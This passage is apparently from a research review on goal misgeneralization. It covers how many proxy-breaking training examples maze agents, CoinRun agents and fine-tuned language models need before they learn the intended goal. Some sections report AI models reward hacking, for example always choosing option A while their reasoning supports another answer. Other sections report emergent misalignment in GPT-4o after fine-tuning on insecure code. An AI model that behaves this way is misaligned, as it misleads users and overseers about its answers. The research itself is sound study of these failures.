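The dish task needs fewer proxy-breaking examples than the corner task, probably mainly because a mouse that goes to the dish has less left to learn. The dish can be anywhere, so the mouse has already learned to find a marked square and plan a route to it, and only has to switch to a different mark to reach the cheese. A mouse that runs to the corner has never needed to look for anything, so it still has to learn to use the cheese's position. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

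The researchers did test the effect of making the dish more or less prominent. The mouse receives the maze as a stack of grids, called channels, in which each cell contains a 0 or a 1. One channel marks the walls, one the mouse and one the cheese. In the main experiment, six identical channels marked the dish. The five extra copies added no information, but the researchers included them to encourage the mouse to follow the dish, because they wanted a clear case of the mouse learning the wrong goal.

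With the dish encoded in a single channel, domain randomization was somewhat robust even at small shares of proxy-breaking examples. Using more channels made the mouse much more likely to learn the wrong goal, even though the maze, the reward and the share stayed the same.

Copies have this effect because of how a network learns. All six channels contain the same numbers, so at the start of training, the weights attached to them receive similar updates. Together, they make the network's response to the dish grow roughly six times as fast as its response to the cheese. In Fazla and Hashemi's condition for the proxy to lead early in training, this corresponds to a proxy strength s of 6 and an intended strength c of 1. The proxy should then lead early whenever

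α < ½(1 − 1/6) ≈ 42%.

The measured threshold was about 1%. The condition assumes labelled examples and an idealized network, so we shouldn't expect a precise match, but the size of the gap suggests that the dish often leads at first and loses later. With a single channel, s and c would be equal, so the dish would have no early lead.

However, some of the robustness with one channel may be due to chance. If no training maze separates the cheese from the dish and their marks are equally prominent, a mouse has no reason to prefer either, so it would reach the cheese first in about half of the test mazes. That would look like partial robustness even at a share of zero.

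The 1% threshold therefore depends partly on how many channels the researchers chose. With one channel, the threshold would probably have been lower or hard to identify, and with twelve it might have been higher. Real inputs can also contain something like extra copies of the proxy, for example when the designer's preferred feature is a small object and the proxy is visible all over the image.

### Colour or shape, with no evidence either way

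With no proxy-breaking examples, the learner's inductive bias decides which goal it learns. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this by training an agent in mazes where it earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line in a random position. "Go to the yellow object" and "go to the line" worked equally well in every training maze. When they then placed the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there.

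The preference for colour also appeared with other objects. In the earlier version by jbkjr and Langosco, an agent trained on a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

The training reward doesn't favour either choice, since the agent never met a yellow gem or a red line in training. Langosco and colleagues call choosing the yellow gem goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines. In the other mazes, one goal was rewarded and the other merely coincided with it because of how the levels were generated. Here, colour is the proxy only because the designer intended the goal to be lines, and the agent could not learn that intention from any number of yellow lines.

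Brown and Young found the opposite preference. They trained each agent to reach an object with one shape and one colour, such as a red cross. In their two-object tests, shape generally influenced the choice more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect of all the features and black the weakest. They link this to earlier evidence that convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, tend to favour shape. But Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, so the type of network can't be the whole explanation. Brown and Young's mazes were smaller, their objects looked different and each stage of training lasted only 3 million steps. They used one random seed per agent, although the pattern held across many agents.

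Their results also suggest a way to measure how strongly a network responds to different features. In their model, every feature has a value, and an object is worth the sum of the values of its features. Training on one object raises the values of its features at different rates. If the features start at zero and don't affect each other, then an object that shares only its colour with the training goal ends up with the fraction

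colour rate ÷ (colour rate + shape rate)

of the goal's value. Suppose the network learns colour twice as fast as shape. After training on yellow lines, a yellow gem is worth two-thirds as much as a yellow line and a red line is worth one-third. The model turns the difference between two values into a probability of choosing one object over the other, and an 89% preference corresponds to a difference of about 2.1.

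In the full model, training on one feature can also change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted 57 parameters to the choices of 298 agents. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents trained on two goals, one after the other. So for simple features, researchers can estimate relative strengths from some training runs and use them to predict the results of others. These estimates are more practical than the strengths in Fazla and Hashemi's theory, which are hard to know in advance, but obtaining them still requires training and testing many agents.

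adamShimi suggested adding proxy-breaking mazes to Langosco and colleagues' maze task, with objects of the same colour but different shapes, so that the agent would follow shape. Neither adamShimi nor Langosco and colleagues varied the share of such mazes, so the 89% doesn't show how large a share is needed, though it is a starting point for an experiment to find out.

### Just below the threshold

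An average score halfway between failure and success could mean that half of the mice learned the intended goal, or that each mouse learned a mixture. Cheese in the Corner provides evidence for mixtures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one trained mouse from each setting and tested it on 122 copies of a single maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Mice trained with higher shares collected the cheese from more positions. Some mice still failed to collect it from certain positions, so a good average score can hide failures that depend on exactly where the cheese is.

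Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, tracked how the agent's goal changed during training. They removed the inner walls from Cheese in the Corner, leaving an open 11 × 11 grid. They kept the network design but replaced PPO with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows them. Because there were only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, they could calculate each policy's regret exactly.

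In one run, the cheese was in the corner in about a third of the rounds and in a random place in the rest. The mouse first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then settled on a fixed route towards the top left that passed through the cheese when possible. It went straight to the cheese only in the last phase. Its regret stayed roughly constant during each phase and dropped quickly between phases.

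About two-thirds of the rounds in this run had randomly placed cheese, a share far above any threshold in the earlier mazes, but the mouse still began by heading for the corner. Evidently, an agent can learn a proxy first even if the proxy isn't right most of the time. Until the mouse learns to use the position of the cheese, the corner is the best place to go, because the cheese is there more often than anywhere else.

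The middle phase shows how a policy can improve without giving up the proxy. In an open grid, any route of upward and leftward steps is a shortest route to the corner. If the cheese lies above the mouse, to its left, or both, the mouse can pick it up without taking a longer route to the corner. This is true for 4,235 of the 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, or about 29%. A mouse that always headed for the corner could therefore collect randomly placed cheese in 29% of rounds. A designer who saw the success rate rise from near zero to 29% could easily mistake this for early progress towards the intended goal.

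Elliott and colleagues also offer a theory of when a learner changes from one policy to another. It applies to an idealized learner that uses a form of Bayesian inference, weighing each policy's regret against its complexity. They measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, which reflects roughly how precisely the network's weights have to be set to produce that performance. The learner prefers the simpler policy until it has seen n* rounds, where

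n* ÷ log n* = difference in complexity ÷ difference in regret.

A mouse that heads for the corner loses nothing when the cheese is there, so its average regret is proportional to α. If α falls tenfold and the difference in complexity stays the same, the right-hand side grows tenfold. A learner that would have switched goals after 10,000 rounds then needs about 128,000 rounds.

For this idealized learner, any share above zero is enough if training lasts long enough, so the threshold depends on the training budget. Elliott and colleagues say it is still an open problem how closely ordinary training follows the theory. In Cheese on a Dish, much longer training with PPO lowered the threshold only slightly, less than the formula predicts.

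Their experiments varied α and the discount (the penalty for delay). They predict that a larger α makes the mouse leave the corner-seeking phases sooner, and that a heavier penalty for delay makes it leave the first, random phase. They were studying the phases and didn't set out to find the smallest share that reliably produces the intended goal.

### Can CoinRun be compared with the mazes?

The 2% figure for CoinRun and the 10% figure for corner-cheese mazes reflect different degrees of success, so they don't show that the mazes need five times as many proxy-breaking examples. At 2%, the CoinRun agent still failed about a third as often as it had originally. At about 10%, the mice in Cheese in the Corner no longer showed clear signs of the wrong goal. The maze threshold would probably be lower if we counted a two-thirds reduction in failures as success, and the CoinRun threshold would be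 higher than 2% if we required nearly perfect behaviour.

The agents differed less than the games did. Abdel Sadek and colleagues followed Langosco and colleagues in adapting the same network design, and both groups multiplied the reward by 0.999 for each step of delay, but other settings differed.

| | CoinRun | Two cheese tasks | Keys and Chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | image | grids of 0s and 1s | grids of 0s and 1s |
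| Training levels | 100,000, reused | new levels throughout | new levels throughout |
| Training steps | 200 million | 200 million | 400 million |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Bonus for varied actions | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Smallest share above zero | 2% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Main measure | how often the agent misses the coin and reaches the end | average score | average score |

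The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the network's weights, was ten times higher in CoinRun. The bonus for varied actions rewards the agent for acting somewhat randomly. This makes it more likely to stumble on a misplaced target and learn from it, so the larger bonus might have helped the CoinRun agent. But the bonus can't be enough by itself, since the mouse in Keys and Chests had one of the same nominal size and still needed a share of about 10%. The groups also scaled their rewards differently, so equal bonuses might not have had equal effects.

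The CoinRun agent must have learned a general rule, at least in part. Because training reused levels, the agent could have memorized where the coin was in the 2,000 unusual ones and moved right in all the others. But memorizing wouldn't have helped in the test levels, which had randomly placed coins in new layouts.

The layout of the levels may explain more. In CoinRun, an agent that has only learned to go right still travels through most of the level and sometimes hits a coin by accident. Its training therefore includes, from the beginning, rounds in which it touched a misplaced coin and rounds in which it didn't, and the algorithm can learn from the difference. In a maze, a mouse on its way to the corner may be moving away from the cheese and get no reward. If this is the reason, a share of 2% should be much less effective when the random coins are placed only where an agent going right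 can't touch them by accident.

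## How large a share do language models need in fine-tuning?

A language model has already learned a great deal from text before fine-tuning, and this changes how many proxy-breaking examples it needs. In one of the most favourable recorded cases, ten proxy-breaking sentences in a training set of 10,000 were enough. At the other extreme, an irrelevant formatting instruction made an agent more likely to search the web needlessly, even though a fifth of the training questions with that instruction didn't call for a search.

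### Ten sentences in ten thousand

The cleanest sweep of this share, and one of the oldest, is a 2020 study by Warstadt and colleagues. It used RoBERTa, a network that learns from text by filling in missing words. They paired each of four linguistic rules, which were the intended ones, with each of five surface rules, which were the proxies, to make 20 sentence-sorting tasks. In one task, the linguistic rule was that the main verb ends in "-ing", and the surface rule was that the sentence contains "the". Both rules put the ambiguous training sentence "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase" in the positive class, since its main verb is "hating". Changing "the vase" to "some vase" makes it a proxy-breaking example, because it still belongs in the positive class but no longer contains "the". The matching negative sentences also have an "-ing" verb, but in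 a subordinate clause, so a model can't succeed just by looking for those three letters.

The linguistic bias score runs from −1 (always the proxy) to 1 (always the intended rule). If a model makes errors equally often in both classes, the score is twice its accuracy minus 1, so a model that follows the intended rule on 75% of the test sentences scores 0.5.

The researchers trained 12 models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version, RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each model on the 20 tasks at four shares of proxy-breaking examples (0, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%) and on nine control tasks, all at three learning rates, for a total of 13 × (20 × 4 + 9) × 3 = 3,471 runs.

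| Words in pretraining | Share at which the intended rule began to overtake the proxy |
|---|---|
| 1 million | transition not complete at 1% |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | around 0 |

In one task, the intended rule was whether a sentence has an irregular past-tense verb such as "slept", and the proxy was whether the sentence is capitalized like a title. RoBERTa-base learned the intended rule from 10 proxy-breaking sentences among 10,000 (0.1%). It went through the training set five times in batches of 16, so at most 50 of its 3,125 batches contained a proxy-breaking sentence. Models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100 such sentences (1%). Those pretrained on 1 million words eventually stopped using the proxy but never learned the intended rule.

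The table combines all 20 tasks and shows the share at which models began to favor the intended rule over the proxy, so producing that rule *reliably* would take a somewhat larger share. Even RoBERTa-base followed the proxy much of the time when no training sentence contradicted it. Most models ignored sentence length even without proxy-breaking examples, but they relied heavily on capitalization.

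An inability to detect the features doesn't explain these differences. In the control tasks, where only one rule fit the labels, nearly all the models could detect nearly all the features. The exceptions were two grammatical features that models trained on fewer than 100 million words handled poorly. The researchers also left out runs that failed a control. The models had mostly learned to detect the intended feature long before they learned to prefer it.

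### How easily can the model detect each rule?

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict how much evidence against a proxy a model would need. They began with a known failure of BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa. When researchers trained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, it learned to answer yes whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first. It therefore accepted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer". BERT learned this proxy even though about 10% of the training examples with overlapping words contradicted it. Other experiments had shown that BERT represents who did what to whom, so it also had the information it needed to do better.

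Their hypothesis was that the outcome depends on the share of proxy-breaking examples and on how *extractable* each feature is, meaning how easily a model can learn to detect it. To measure extractability, they trained a classifier to detect the feature from successively larger amounts of data. At each stage, the classifier predicted the labels of the next block of examples, at a cost in bits of

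cost = sum of −log₂(probability given to the correct label).

Encoding an example's label takes one bit if the classifier guesses at random between two labels, and about 0.015 bits if it predicts the correct label with 99% confidence. The total over all examples is the feature's minimum description length (MDL), which is low if the classifier learns the feature quickly. The relative extractability of the intended feature is the proxy's MDL divided by the intended feature's MDL. A ratio above 1 means the intended feature is easier to detect than the proxy.

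The first experiments used artificial sequences of ten numbers, where the proxy was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the intended rule was whether it contained a 1, the relative extractability was about 1.3. A small network trained from scratch made no errors on proxy-breaking sequences once these formed 0.1% of its 200,000 training examples. When the intended rule was whether the first and last numbers matched, the relative extractability was about 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when a large portion of the data contradicted the proxy.

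They then built 20 pairs of features for a task in which the model had to recognize grammatical English sentences. In one pair, the intended rule was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the proxy was that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" breaks the proxy, because "lawyer" is singular but the sentence is ungrammatical. Each training set started with 2,000 examples, and the share of proxy-breaking examples was 0, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. For each pair, the researchers recorded the lowest share at which the model was almost perfect.

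Models needed a smaller share of proxy-breaking examples when the intended feature was more extractable relative to the proxy. The rank correlation between relative extractability and this share was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean that the share always fell as relative extractability rose. When the intended feature was clearly easier to detect, models learned it even with no proxy-breaking examples. Extractability can therefore be used to estimate the relative strength of two features before fine-tuning, which Fazla and Hashemi's theory can't do. But it only ranks tasks and doesn't give the share that a new task will need.

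As Lovering and colleagues say, a correlation also can't show that making a feature easier to detect would lower the threshold. Chiang's toy experiment is closer to a causal test, because a network that first practised on the symbols learned the intended rule in fewer than half as many steps.

The thresholds for the English tasks may also be too low. All the proxy-breaking examples had the proxy feature without the intended one, so a model could get everything right by requiring *both* features, which is still reliance on the proxy. The researchers couldn't easily generate sentences with only the intended feature, so their English tests couldn't reveal this. They could generate such cases for the number sequences, and networks often failed on them when the intended rule was hard to detect. Warstadt and colleagues avoided the problem by including both kinds of proxy-breaking sentence.

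### From labels to rewards

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated this design with rewards instead of labels. They gave GPT-2 the beginning of a film review with a short prefix and had it continue the text. They rewarded the model for a positive continuation if the prefix had the intended feature, and for a negative one if it didn't. A second network scored how positive the continuation was. They trained on 24,576 prompts with PPO, the algorithm used for the maze mice and CoinRun agents.

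| Intended feature | Proxy feature | Relative extractability | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dash at the start | even number of spaces | 5.64 | 0 |
| "film" instead of "movie" | prefix begins with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| high rating out of 10 | the word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| even number of spaces | dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |

"Share needed" is the share at which the model earned a high reward on prompts with only the proxy feature. The 50% in the last row is misleading because the model had stopped following the proxy without learning the intended rule. At that share, half the training prompts have only the proxy, a quarter have both features and a quarter have neither, so negative text is the correct output for three-quarters of them. The reward on prompts with both features dropped sharply, and Cruz and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to write negative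 text whatever the prompt.

On most tasks, though not the rating task, a larger share of proxy-breaking examples didn't clearly help models handle prompts with only the intended feature, which never appeared in training. A designer who tested only the kind of proxy-breaking example used in training could easily miss this failure.

Reinforcement learning may need a larger share of proxy-breaking examples than labelled training does. In the number task where the intended rule was whether a sequence contains a 1, Lovering and colleagues' network made no errors when 0.1% of its training examples broke the proxy. Cruz and colleagues trained a different network on a similar task with rewards, and report that it reached more than 90% of the maximum reward at a share of 10%. Rewards could explain the difference, because the rewarded network, like the maze mouse, was never shown the right answer.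 But Cruz and colleagues also changed the vocabulary size and the form of the answer, so this comparison can't settle whether rewards were the cause.

Newer models can also learn a proxy this way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained ten instruction-tuned models (models already trained to follow requests) on 1,266 multiple-choice maths questions. In one version, the correct answer was always option A. In the other, they shuffled the options, so always choosing A would fail about three-quarters of the time. The experiment compares training sets with 0% and about 75% proxy-breaking examples, and tests no share in between.

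When the correct answer was always A in fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B later chose A on 94% of shuffled test questions and got only 31% right. After fine-tuning with shuffled answer positions, it chose A 26% of the time and got 82% right. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly didn't learn to favor A, so fine-tuning without proxy-breaking examples doesn't always produce the proxy.

The models had often kept the skill and changed only which answer they chose. For Qwen2.5 3B, a second model acting as judge found that the written reasoning supported the correct answer but the model chose a wrong one on about 66% of test questions, compared with 6% after shuffled training. A stricter check, which looked only for the correct number in the reasoning, found 19%. Mishra and colleagues then gave the affected models 200 more training steps with shuffled options. Qwen2.5 3B recovered almost completely on the maths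 questions. Two of the three copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose A on about 84% of questions in a small test on other subjects.

### When should an agent search?

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the share of proxy-breaking examples in steps. Their agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could search the web or run Python code. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 maths questions, which usually benefit from code. In the main version of the experiment, every factual question and no maths question included a cue that was irrelevant to whether a search was needed, such as an instruction to put the final answer between two tags.

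They then tested the agent on maths questions with and without the cue and compared how often it searched. The test questions came from DeepMath, which also supplied the training questions, and from GSM8K, which contains easier word problems that the agent hadn't trained on.

| Questions with the cue that were factual | Extra searches on DeepMath (percentage points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (percentage points) |
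|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect largely disappears between 80% and 70%. A threshold of 20% to 30% would be far above RoBERTa's, but these percentages count only questions with the cue, and the choice of denominator can considerably change the comparison. A factual question without the cue also contradicts the rule "search when you see the cue and not otherwise". Suppose the cue always appeared in 500 of the 1,000 questions. At 80%, 100 maths questions would have the cue and 100 factual questions would lack it, so 20% of the whole training set would break the rule. If the researchers had instead added the cue to some maths questions without removing it from any factual ones, the same 80% would mean 125 proxy-breaking questions, or 12.5% of the training set.

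The threshold may also be high because following the proxy barely reduces the agent's reward. The reward depends only on the final answer, so an agent can run a useless search on a maths problem, ignore the results and still earn full reward. When all the training questions with the cue were factual, the agent got 48.8% of DeepMath questions right with the cue and 57.4% without it, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap was already 3.6 points before training (54.6% with the cue and 58.2% without), so the searches may have lowered accuracy by about five points, which is a weak incentive to stop searching.

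Yang and colleagues removed the effect by subtracting 0.5 from the reward for every tool call that another model judged unnecessary. With this penalty, the agent almost never searched on the maths tests, with or without the cue, and its accuracy held up.

The jump between 70% and 80% is striking, but each setting was tested in a single run of only 30 training steps. Telling a sharp threshold from luck would take several runs per setting.

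### A mark next to the right answer

The closest modern counterpart to Warstadt and colleagues' sweep is *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (Jia and Wu, 2026), which fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labelled multiple-choice questions. It put "(Reward: 5)" next to the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" next to every other option. The label was always correct, so a model could match it either by answering the question or by picking the option with the higher reward.

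When the researchers moved the mark to a wrong option, models trained with marks chose that option on 97–100% of commonsense questions, compared with 12–16% for models trained on the same questions without marks. When no option was marked, the models trained with marks still averaged 72–78% correct, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

They then varied the mark's reliability. On GSM8K maths questions, they marked the correct option with probability *p* and a random wrong option otherwise, while leaving the label correct. A question with the mark on a wrong option is a proxy-breaking example in the same sense as in the mazes. Because every question has a mark, the share of these examples is 1 − *p*. They tested shares from 50% down to 0, and repeated the 10%, 5% and 2% runs with three random seeds.

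All the models followed the mark much more as its reliability approached 100%, but the rise began at a different point for each model. When 5% of the training examples broke the proxy, Gemma 2 followed the mark less often than Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 did. In single runs with a fourth model, Olmo 3, the model began to depend strongly on the mark only at a higher reliability when the researchers updated all its weights, instead of training a small set of added weights as they did elsewhere. The threshold therefore depends on the model and the fine-tuning method, even for the same kind of proxy.

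This is still much coarser than the 2020 sweep. RoBERTa's transitions all happened at shares of 1% or less, below the smallest share that Jia and Wu repeated across seeds. No published sweep appears to include repeated runs at 0.1% and 0.3% for an instruction-tuned or reinforcement-trained language model, so it is unclear whether ten examples in 10,000 would ever be enough for such a model.

On GSM8K, the models' accuracy without a mark also fell, from 81–87% at a share of 50% to 32–41% at a share of 0. Jia and Wu didn't see this loss on the commonsense questions. The two experiments used different formats and training settings, so the subject matter might not be the cause of the difference.

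Another of their experiments shows that examples without the proxy aren't necessarily evidence against it. They marked the correct option in only 1–10% of the training questions and left the rest unmarked. As the marked share rose, models got fewer questions right when the mark was on a wrong option, and even at 1% they scored below models trained without marks. Under Abdel Sadek and colleagues' formal definition, an unmarked question would count as proxy-breaking for the same reason as a maze whose corner is walled off. But the rule "follow the mark if there is one, and otherwise answer the question" is right on every training example. To discourage this rule, a designer needs questions where the mark is on a wrong option.

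### Mixtures that resemble proxy-breaking data

Some other experiments varied the make-up of the training data, but not the proxy-breaking examples in quite this sense. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) built data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples had a misleading pattern. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using ordinary fine-tuning on correct responses and two methods, DPO and KTO, that use examples of both good and bad responses. Across nine tasks, this produced 162 trained models.

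In some tasks, the preferred response contained an irrelevant feature, such as a date, that the rejected response lacked. An example without this pattern gives the model less reason to rely on dates, but doesn't necessarily penalize it for doing so. Other tasks were closer to the maze design. In one, the patterned examples were maths problems whose answers all lay between 1 and 5, so a problem with a larger answer contradicted the rule "guess a small number".

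When Shuieh and colleagues raised the share of training examples with the pattern from 10% to 90%, accuracy fell sharply if the pattern was to reply "no answer" to questions about a document. If the pattern was small numerical answers, accuracy fell modestly for the two preference methods and in some cases rose for ordinary fine-tuning. They measured accuracy on broader test sets and did not isolate cases where the pattern and the task disagree. They also tested only two shares, which are too far apart to locate a threshold.

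*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a somewhat finer experiment with models that answer questions about pictures. It varied the share of fine-tuning data in which a misleading association leads models to wrong answers, from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points. Accuracy improved on new kinds of misleading association but fell on ordinary pictures. The experiment varies proxy-breaking examples for many proxies at once, and it tests no share between 0 and 20%.

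OpenAI's experiments concern a different problem, known as emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad responses, such as code with security holes, sometimes starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with different proportions of good and bad responses. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code it took 75%.

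The good responses in these mixtures resemble proxy-breaking examples because a model that always behaves badly would get them wrong. The bad responses differ from ambiguous examples because their labels train the model to do something the designer doesn't want, whereas an agent in a maze with the cheese in the corner is still rewarded for reaching the cheese. Adding good responses mainly dilutes the bad labels. The 25% and 75% figures therefore measure how much bad data GPT-4o tolerated in two subjects, and neither is a threshold for choosing between two rules that both fit the data.

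Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, or 140 examples, only 0.1% of its responses were misaligned. (The paper gives 120 examples in one place and 200 in another.) Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. Including 1,500 secure responses in the original 6,000 didn't fully prevent the misalignment, which suggests that the timing of the good examples matters. Some of a broader set of bad behaviours hadn't fully returned to their original levels even after 180 steps.

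They also found signs of a change inside GPT-4o before any misaligned answers appeared. A pattern of activity that is strongest on text from toxic characters grew noticeably stronger when only 5% of the data was bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. If proxy goals develop in a similar way, a model with perfect test behaviour could already be partway towards learning the wrong rule, but these experiments didn't test that.

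### Does more pretraining lower the threshold?

More pretraining probably reduces the share needed for Warstadt and colleagues' tasks, since the two consistently went together. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, however. They chose a model size to suit each amount of text, so size could have contributed. RoBERTa-base, the only model with 30 billion words of pretraining, was also trained on news and web pages, while the others were trained only on Wikipedia and books. More importantly, all the intended rules were about grammar, which is often useful for predicting words in ordinary text, whereas knowing whether a sentence contains "the" rarely is.

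If Lovering and colleagues are right about extractability, pretraining should lower the threshold only when it makes the intended rule easier *relative to the proxy*. Jia and Wu's results fit this. Their models had learned from far more text than RoBERTa, yet with no proxy-breaking examples they followed the mark almost every time. Pretraining had made the questions easier to answer, but copying the marked option was presumably easier still. This happened even when the mark had no familiar meaning. Models trained with "Florp" in place of "Reward" chose the marked option on 99–100% of questions when it was wrong.

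For the tool-using agent, by contrast, the cue's meaning mattered a lot. A line naming a web index as the question's source raised unnecessary searches on GSM8K by 39.2 percentage points. When Yang and colleagues replaced the cues on the same factual questions with ones that looked like computer code, searches on the maths tests rose by at most 3.5 points. Both kinds of cue correlated perfectly with searching during training, so the agent's earlier associations between web sources and searching probably made it more likely to learn the wrong rule.

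A likely reason for the difference from "Florp" is that Jia and Wu's mark pointed directly to the answer on every question. The code-like cue only indicated which tool to use, which the agent could usually tell from the question itself. A model may need help from pretraining to learn a cue that saves so little work.

The agent also had to be good at using a tool before it associated a cue with that tool. Code-like cues on maths questions led to few extra uses of Python on factual questions, and the agent had barely improved at the maths during training. Greater competence can therefore make an agent more vulnerable to a proxy, at least when the proxy is about when to use a newly learned skill.

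Earlier training can also bias a model against the intended rule. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, studied this by giving GPT-3 16 worked examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. The examples might be positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews, so the labels could refer to either sentiment or subject. The models strongly favored sentiment.

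Si and colleagues then replaced half of the examples with ones that contradicted the model's likely guess. When they wanted an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 to use an unusual feature, such as length or punctuation, instead of the standard one, the replacement raised its average rate of doing so from 30.5% to 51.6%, which is about chance. In a task about whether one sentence implies another, the rate rose only from 34.7% to 35.4% when the intended feature was whether the second sentence contained a negative word. A 50% share was far from enough here, although eight examples in a prompt are much weaker training than thousands of weight updates. Adding explanations to the examples worked better on average for this model than replacing half of them.

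The same GPT-3 experiments show that further training can change a model's preference. On sentence pairs, the original model tended to follow shallow features such as shared words, while the instruction-tuned version preferred the standard meaning of the task. This helps a designer who wants the standard task but makes an unusual rule harder to teach.

Some evidence suggests that strong preferences also survive ordinary fine-tuning. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned on a set of logic problems called PrOntoQA, failed on versions whose content was nonsensical or contradicted common sense. The paper attributes this to the model's biases from pretraining, which it says were stronger on PrOntoQA than on a second set of problems, where fine-tuning worked better. The experiment didn't vary the share of problems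 that contradict common sense, so it can't show how many would have overcome the bias.

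## Is it the share, the number, the variety or the timing of the examples that matters?

RoBERTa learned the intended rule in one task when 0.1% of its training sentences broke the proxy. With the same share of proxy-breaking mazes, the mice in the main maze experiments still ran to the dish or the corner. Two training runs with the same share can still differ in how many proxy-breaking examples they include, how varied those examples are and when they appear.

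### Turning shares into counts

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained their mice on batches of 256 new mazes, going over each batch five times before discarding it. At 128 steps per maze, the number of mazes in a run of 200 million steps was

200,000,000 ÷ 128 = 1,562,500.

Multiplying this by the share gives the number of proxy-breaking mazes. Runs in Keys and Chests were twice as long, so the same share there gives twice as many proxy-breaking mazes.

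| Task | Share | Proxy-breaking examples | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese on a Dish | 0.1% | about 1,600 mazes | no |
| Cheese on a Dish | 1% | about 15,600 mazes | yes |
| Cheese in the Corner | 1% | about 15,600 mazes | no |
| Cheese in the Corner | 10% | about 156,000 mazes | yes |
| Keys and Chests | 10% | about 312,500 mazes | yes |
| CoinRun | 2% | about 2,000 levels, reused | large improvement |
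| RoBERTa, irregular verbs against capitals | 0.1% | 10 sentences, each used five times | yes |

The share and number of proxy-breaking examples needed both differ between settings. Ten sentences were enough for RoBERTa, but 15,600 mazes were not in Cheese in the Corner. Long gaps between proxy-breaking examples don't explain the difference. At a share of 0.1%, about 23% of the mouse's batches contained at least one proxy-breaking maze, compared with at most 1.6% of RoBERTa's.

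We can't conclude from these counts that a language model learns a thousand times more from each example than the mouse does. RoBERTa had already learned from about 30 billion words, while the mouse had to learn to navigate from the same mazes that were supposed to correct its goal. RoBERTa was also given the right answer for every sentence, and the mouse was never given right answers.

A mouse can also get more than one attempt at the same maze. In Cheese on a Dish, an attempt ends when the mouse reaches the dish. If the same maze then restarts, as it does in the tests, a mouse that walks 12 steps to the dish gets about ten attempts in 128 steps. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse that runs to the empty corner and stays there uses all 128 steps in one attempt. This could be another reason the dish task needed fewer proxy-breaking mazes.

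The CoinRun results suggest that the examples don't all have to be different. At a share of 2%, the agent trained on 2,000 proxy-breaking levels out of 100,000 and learned to chase misplaced coins in levels it had never seen. If it spent equal time in each level, it took about 4 million steps in those 2,000. A mouse at a share of 1% took about 2 million steps in 15,600 proxy-breaking mazes, so the CoinRun agent had twice as much experience in about an eighth as many levels. The two games differ too much to tell how much the repetition helped.

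### Does a smaller share work if training lasts longer?

Training for longer at a fixed share increases the number of proxy-breaking examples, which wouldn't help if only the share mattered. If only the number mattered, training ten times as long would make up for a share ten times smaller.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained three mice at each share in Cheese on a Dish for up to 1,500 million steps and tested them every 100 million. At a share of 0.1%, the mice were still chasing the dish after 200 million steps but gradually stopped with more training. At lower shares, extra training helped less and less, and 1,500 million steps were not enough to stop them.

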